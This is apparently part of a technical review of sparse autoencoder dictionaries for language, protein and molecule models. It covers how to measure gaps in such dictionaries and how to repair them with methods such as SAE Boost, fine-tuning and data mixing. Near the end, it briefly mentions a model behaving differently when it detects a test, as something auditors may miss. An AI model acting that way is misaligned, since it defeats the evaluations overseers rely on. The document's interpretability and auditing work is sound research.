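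Reusable labels would be especially useful for proteins, because interpreting individual latents still depends heavily on manual review by experts, as *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) appears to start from a ready-made dictionary. It describes an SAE for ESMC, a 6-billion-parameter protein model, in which GPT-5 has labeled all 16,384 latents, 1,189 of them as related to catalysis. Any mistakes in such labels would carry over to every study that reuses them.

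### Molecules written in a different order

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, report high agreement between SAEs of different sizes, but this doesn't show transfer because the SAEs were all fitted to the same model. They trained a 25-million-parameter model on about 300 million drug-like molecules, then fitted ReLU SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents to each layer. For every latent in a smaller SAE, they found the latent in a larger one with the most similar writing direction. When they matched the 4,096-latent SAE to the 8,192-latent one at layer 1, the average best cosine similarity was 0.940, and more than 80% of the smaller SAE's latents had a match above 0.9. In deeper layers the average was still about 0.90, but only 55–65% of latents had a match above 0.9.

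Random directions would give an average best cosine of about 0.17, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But all these SAEs were trained on the same model and the same kind of molecules. The result shows that many latents depend little on the dictionary's size, but it doesn't show that a dictionary would work on another model. The comparison also only matches the smaller SAE's latents to the larger one's. The larger SAE's 8,192 latents can't each have a separate match among the smaller one's 4,096, and the comparison doesn't show what the rest represent.

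Another of their experiments does test dictionary reuse. The same molecule can have several SMILES strings, depending on which atom the string starts with. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC. The model and the SAEs had seen only one standard string per molecule, so Varadi and colleagues gave them non-standard ones. This is an unusually clean test because the format changes while the chemistry stays the same. The medical exam questions did not separate format from content.

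In the first layer, the active latents for the two versions overlapped by about 97% (the number in common divided by the number active in either). Overlap was lower in deeper layers, and the strengths of the latents changed more than which latents were active. Larger dictionaries were less robust than small ones. The high overlap in the first layer may not mean much, though, because latents there can simply detect the current symbol, as they did in the protein model with shuffled weights. In deeper layers, the model itself may handle strings that weren't in its training data poorly, so the SAE isn't necessarily the cause of the lower overlap. Comparing the model's activations on the two versions would help to show whether the change comes from the model or the SAE.

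Finally, they reused the latents to predict how strongly molecules act on 30 biological targets, using data that was not in the SAE's training set. The average error was 0.730 with SAE latents and 1.057 with the model's own activations. Fingerprints, a standard method that lists a molecule's fragments without a language model, had the lowest error, 0.689. On four tests of how the body handles a drug, the latents did slightly better than fingerprints but mostly worse than networks trained for those tasks.

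The dictionary is useful on new molecules, but its large advantage over the model's own activations is probably exaggerated. The predictor was a set of decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time. This works well for latents, because each may represent a chemical group, but puts raw activations at a disadvantage, because their individual entries have no particular meaning. A linear predictor would have been a fairer test of whether the SAE adds anything.

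## How can gaps in a dictionary be found and filled?

An existing dictionary can work fairly well on new text, images or molecules and still lack latents that a new user needs. Researchers have tried several ways to fill these gaps. One of the least compute-intensive is to add a small second SAE trained on the first one's errors. Finding the gaps is harder than filling them, because the usual scores reveal large gaps but not always small ones that matter.

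### What the usual scores reveal

The obvious check for gaps is to run the SAE on the new text and compare its explained variance, its L0 and the model's next-token loss with their values on general text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) reports all three for an SAE on layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on FineWeb-Edu and then run on three other kinds of text.

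| Text | Explained variance | Loss with the SAE in place | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (FineWeb-Edu) | 0.719 | 2.385 | 50 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.935 | 47 |
| Russian web text | 0.455 | 4.716 | 57 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 2.464 | 56 |

A drop in explained variance is a clear sign of a gap in the dictionary. It falls by 15 points on chemistry and 26 on Russian. L0 is much less useful because it falls slightly on chemistry and rises about as much on the UN debates, where explained variance hardly changes, as it does on Russian.

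The paper describes these numbers as changes in loss, but they look like total losses, since an increase of 2.385 on ordinary text would multiply the model's perplexity by about 11. Comparing them directly would be misleading. The SAE reconstructs chemistry badly, yet the loss is lowest there, probably because the passages are easy to predict. To measure the damage done by the SAE, one has to subtract the model's own loss on the same text.

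An SAE can have a gap in a domain even when it explains about as much variance there as on general text. The Llama Scope SAE that Koriagin and colleagues also tested explained 0.668 of the variance on UN debates and 0.672 on general text, but adding 1,024 latents trained on the debates raised the explained variance there to 0.756.

Explained variance can also fall when nothing is missing, because of massive activations. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the main direction perfectly and misses 20% of the variance outside it, on both old and new text. If the main direction holds 97% of the variance on the old text and 90% on the new, the unexplained share rises from 0.6% to 2%. In some models these activations occur mostly on the first token of a text, so shorter documents could be enough to change the score. Delisle and Tan avoid this problem by measuring only the error outside the main direction:

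$$\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{P}_\perp(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{P}_\perp(\mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}])\|_2^2}$$

where $\mathbf{P}_\perp$ removes the part of a vector that lies along the main direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained about 67% of the variance outside it. The 71.9% in the table is close to that, so massive activations probably don't inflate it much, although the two groups used different layers.

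Explained variance and loss can also diverge, so both are worth checking. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions.

### Why small gaps are harder to find

Averages like these can hide a missing direction that is small but determines what the model does, as the earlier refusal example showed. Inspecting the worst-reconstructed tokens helps only partly, because that direction can be small even on the token where it matters.

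Looking at which latents are active doesn't solve this either. *Qwen-Scope* describes a collection of texts by its footprint, the set of latents active at the end of at least one text:

$$F(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcup_i \{\,j : f_j(\mathbf{x}_i) > 0\,\}$$

The footprint can show that two benchmarks test similar abilities. But it leaves out any feature that has no latent, so an unfamiliar domain may have the same footprint as a familiar one.

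With labeled examples of a concept, one could test directly whether the dictionary is missing it by training the same kind of linear probe on the activation $\mathbf{x}$, the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If the concept is readable from the activation but not from the reconstruction, the SAE has discarded it. If it is readable from the error, a second SAE trained on the error might learn it. If it is readable from the reconstruction but not from any small group of latents, the dictionary has kept the information but spread it across many latents, and training on the error might not help. Smith and colleagues compared probes trained on activations and on reconstructions for detecting harmful requests, and found that the reconstruction probes did worse, by a much larger margin on new text.

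### A second SAE for the first one's errors

Koriagin and colleagues call their repair SAE Boost. They freeze the original SAE, run it on text from the new domain, and record its error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. A second SAE reads the same activation and learns to predict this error:

$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{res}}_{\text{dec}}\;\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{res}}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{res}}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

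where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is a sparsity penalty. The final reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}$.

Both SAEs read $\mathbf{x}$, so one can merge them into a single wider dictionary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}} = \begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}} & \mathbf{W}^{\text{res}}_{\text{dec}}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{f}\\ \mathbf{f}^{\text{res}}\end{bmatrix} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

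*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves more generally that adding the reconstructions of several SAEs is equivalent to concatenating their features. SAE Boost keeps the original latents' directions, thresholds and positions, so any labels that were correct before are still correct. It therefore reuses the original dictionary, and only the new latents need to be interpreted.

For each domain, the researchers trained a second SAE with 1,024 latents on 1 billion tokens. This SAE averaged five active latents per token, compared with 50 for the original. The table shows explained variance before and after adding the second SAE.

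| Domain | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.551 → 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 → 0.725 | 0.657 → 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 → 0.774 | 0.668 → 0.756 |

The model's loss fell in all six cases, with the largest drop for Qwen on Russian, from 4.716 to 2.060. On general text, explained variance stayed within 0.002 of 0.719 for Qwen and within 0.004 of 0.672 for Llama.

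The gains for Qwen were large in other languages too. Japanese rose from 0.348 to 0.695, and all seven languages tested ended between 0.69 and 0.75. Russian improved much less for Llama because Llama Scope already handled it almost as well as general text. The two general SAEs were trained on different web corpora, which may explain this contrast, although the language models also differ.

The paper doesn't control for the capacity added by the second SAE. Adding it makes about 10% more latents active on each token, which would normally improve reconstruction on any text. A second SAE of the same size, trained on another billion tokens of general text, would show how much of the gain comes from training on the domain. This control is especially important for Llama's 8.8-point gain on UN debates, because the original SAE already reconstructed the debates as accurately as general text.

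The new latents seem specific to their domains. For the chemistry latent "oxygen in chemical contexts", the three original latents with the most similar directions represent numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. The researchers chose only five latents for this comparison, and for another of them, "chemistry energy values", one of the closest original latents represents chemical reaction terms. Explanations predicted activations better for the new latents than for the original ones, with an average score of 0.75 compared with 0.67. But the researchers scored the new latents on chemistry and the original ones on general text, so chemistry may just be easier to explain.

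### Why the new latents stay quiet on general text

Adding a chemistry SAE to a general one could easily make reconstructions of ordinary text worse. Two design choices help to prevent this.

The second SAE has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing when none of its latents is active. A bias of length 0.5 would add about 0.25 to the squared error on every general token if it were at right angles to the existing error.

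The latents also have fixed thresholds. During training, the SAE keeps an average of five latents active per token across each batch. The researchers then convert this rule into thresholds set using text from the domain. As with JumpReLU, no latent then activates on a token that fits none of them. The second SAE trained on UN debates adds five active latents per token on the debates and almost none on general text.

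But the second SAE never sees general text in training, so it isn't penalized for activating on it. Koriagin and colleagues found that SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. The reduction became minimal after about 200 million tokens. Early in training, the latents may represent broad patterns that also occur outside the domain.

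So the domain score alone can't show when to stop training. If the trend in the later scaling study by Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov held, an SAE with 1,024 latents would need only about 1–3 million different activations before its explained variance levelled off. This extrapolates far below the widths they tested, but it suggests that an SAE could look fully trained on chemistry long before it stopped disturbing other text.

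Activating more latents also increases interference. Raising the average number of active latents from five to 50 per token increased explained variance on UN debates only from 0.774 to 0.798, and about 22 of the new latents then activated on each token of general text.

### Adding several domains at once

A user can attach several of these SAEs and add up their outputs:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{\mathbf{e}}^{(i)}$$

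Attaching the chemistry, Russian and UN SAEs together to Qwen's SAE gave slightly lower explained variance in each domain than attaching only the matching one. Explained variance fell from 0.716 to 0.711 on chemistry, from 0.725 to 0.714 on Russian and from 0.774 to 0.770 on UN debates. On general text it was between 0.712 and 0.715, depending on the test.

Related domains might combine less well. Each SAE learns to correct the original error by itself, so two of them can correct the same mistake twice. Suppose the original dictionary misses a feature of size $s$, and $N$ added SAEs each write it back perfectly. The remaining squared error is

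$$(N-1)^2\,s^2$$

If the added SAEs all correct the same missing feature, the error disappears with one SAE, is as large as before the repair with two, and is four times as large with three. Chemistry, Russian and diplomacy probably share few missing features, but medicine and biology may share many. Training each new SAE on the error left by all the earlier ones would avoid double correction, but then one couldn't freely remove an earlier SAE.

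### Fine-tuning, extending and stitching

Koriagin and colleagues compared SAE Boost with three other repairs, using 1 billion domain tokens for each. In full fine-tuning, they continued training every weight of the original SAE on the domain. For the extended SAE, they added 1,024 new latents to the original dictionary and trained only those. For SAE stitching, they fine-tuned a copy of the original SAE, took the 1,024 latents whose directions had changed most, and inserted them into the original.

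The table shows explained variance for Qwen. Each cell gives the score on the new domain, followed by the score on general text after the repair.

| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.571 / 0.719 | 0.455 / 0.719 | 0.693 / 0.719 |
| SAE Boost | 0.716 / 0.719 | 0.725 / 0.719 | 0.774 / 0.719 |
| Extended SAE (best version) | 0.726 / 0.714 | 0.741 / 0.708 | 0.774 / 0.716 |
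| SAE stitching | 0.590 / 0.715 | 0.505 / 0.702 | 0.703 / 0.719 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 / 0.448 | 0.829 / 0.517 | 0.850 / 0.515 |

Full fine-tuning gives by far the best score on each new domain, and SAE Boost achieves about half to three quarters of that gain. But full fine-tuning makes the dictionary much worse on general text. The unexplained share of the variance there rises from 28% to between 48% and 55%, even though more latents activate per token (66 to 95 instead of 50).

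This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while it learns new ones. A latent that never activates on chemistry text gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it should not change. The damage presumably comes mostly from latents that activate on both kinds of text. If training on chemistry turns such a latent's writing direction by 30 degrees, the latent can reconstruct at most three quarters of the squared length of its old feature. Its old label may also become inaccurate.

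The extended SAE does slightly better than SAE Boost on chemistry and Russian, and ties with it on UN debates. Similar results are expected because, when the old latents are frozen, both methods train the new ones to reduce the same remaining error. The main difference is probably how the active latents are chosen. An extended SAE chooses them from the old and new latents together, while SAE Boost chooses a small number of new ones separately. The extended SAE used more active latents on every domain, such as 71 per token on Russian compared with 62, so its small lead is hard to interpret. The main advantages of SAE Boost are that it affects general text less and that a user can detach it.

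SAE stitching barely helped. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the transplanted latents failed to capture new features because they had started out representing general text. The transplanted latents may also duplicate original latents still in the dictionary, which was the problem when researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

### An earlier comparison on textbooks

In 2024, researchers had already compared three ways to get an SAE for a single subject, using school and college textbooks and the first-generation Gemma 2B: fine-tuning a general SAE on the subject, training a small SAE on it from scratch, and training a small SAE on the general SAE's error, much as SAE Boost does. The general SAE had eight times as many latents as each small one. Each subject had only 1–10 million tokens.

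Fine-tuning and training from scratch preserved the model's predictions marginally better than the residual SAE (the one trained on the error). But the residual SAE's latents activated less often on ordinary web text and were less similar to those in the general SAE. Two people rated 100 maths latents from the residual SAE and 100 from the SAE trained from scratch, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They rated the residual SAE's latents as more specific to maths on average, and the results for biology were similar.

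The fine-tuned SAE hardly changed. Its latents activated about as often on web text as before, and their most activating examples led to the same interpretations. It seems to have improved by slightly adjusting many old latents, without learning new ones. Koriagin and colleagues found severe forgetting instead, but they used at least 100 times as much text. A short fine-tune may improve the scores without filling the gap, while a long one fills more of it but overwrites the general dictionary.

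Muhamed and colleagues used 14 million tokens for physics, which falls between these cases. Their use of retrieved web text may have limited the damage, but they didn't measure how well their physics SAE still reconstructed general text.

The textbook study covers one small model and presents its conclusions as tentative. Still, its results agree with those for SAE Boost on the main trade-off. Fine-tuning is better for reconstructing one domain, while training on the old dictionary's error is better for finding what that dictionary lacks.

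### Changing the training mixture

Another option is to add domain text to the general text and train a new SAE on both. If a share $m$ of the mixture comes from the domain, a feature's frequency becomes

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\,p_{\text{web}} + m\,p_{\text{domain}}$$

In the earlier example with medical and programming features, a mixture with 10% medical text raises the medical feature's saving from 0.000025 to about 0.0013 per token. The programming feature's saving falls only from 0.0025 to 0.00225. Both savings are well above the cut-off of 0.0001, so one SAE could learn both features.

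Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that even its SAE with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items more broadly, such as bombs and drugs. To fill this gap, the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mixture. In the new SAE, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to the spread of viral particles.

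Anthropic presents this result as preliminary and doesn't report how much synthetic text the mixture contained, whether latents for other subjects got worse, or how well the new latents detect real requests. Synthetic text can also have a recognisable style, which an SAE might learn along with the subject, just as the medical SAEs may have learned the exam layout.

Mixing is probably the best choice for anyone about to train a general SAE anyway. For an existing SAE, it requires another full training run and new interpretations for every latent.

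### Wider and better-trained general SAEs

The remaining approach is to improve the general dictionary so that it needs fewer repairs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with about a million. The SAEs' training text came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's.

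Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, and their automated interpretability scores did not change much. The researchers also fine-tuned SAEs for the chat models on conversations made up of prompts from two public datasets and answers from the Gemma models. These SAEs may therefore have some of the latents for chat behaviour that training on web text alone would not produce.

This breadth requires a lot of storage and training. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters for the whole collection. For one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the encoder and decoder of a million-latent SAE hold more than 5 billion weights, while a second SAE with 1,024 latents would hold about 5 million.

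The evaluations don't show how many gaps remain. McDougall and colleagues used text from the training distribution unless noted otherwise, and they describe how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem.

Other recent releases are narrower. *Qwen-Scope* has SAEs with 32,000 to 128,000 latents, trained on the company's own pretraining data. It excluded extremely large activations from training, so users should be careful with the first token of a text, where many of these occur. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* trained its SAEs only on FineWeb-Edu. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAE trained on the same dataset had an explained variance of 0.348 on Japanese, so these SAEs may well have similar gaps in other languages.

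More latents don't always help either. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the same paper found that 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently than 16,000 at the same L0. The researchers suggest that the larger dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces. SAEs on the residual stream did not generally have this problem.

Better training can reduce some errors without new text. Delisle and Tan removed the main direction from the activations before training an SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error outside that direction by 34% with the same number of active latents, although the other models they tested improved by less than 5%. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) uses random masking during training to discourage shortcuts that may work only on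 the training text. It reports less absorption and better concept detection, but somewhat lower explained variance. Neither method can add a latent for a feature that the training text doesn't contain.

### Someone has to choose the domain

SAE Boost, fine-tuning and targeted mixing all start with text from a domain that somebody suspects is missing from the dictionary. They don't require much prior knowledge. Five biographies were enough to guide the retrieval for the job classifier, but the researchers who supplied them already knew which task they wanted to improve. Anthropic likewise knew to look for biological weapons.

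A developer who doesn't know what is missing could start by recording the tokens that the SAE reconstructs worst during the model's actual use, then group them by content and train a second SAE for each large group. This would probably have found Qwen's problems with Russian and chemistry. It is much less likely to find a small direction that rarely appears and hardly changes the reconstruction error, such as one that makes a model behave differently when it detects a test.

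Widening a general SAE doesn't require a list of missing domains, but it tends to add latents for common features before rare ones. The most practical approach for an auditor may be to start with a broad SAE, add latents for every risk they can name, and also use methods that don't depend on the dictionary, such as linear probes and tests of the model's behaviour.
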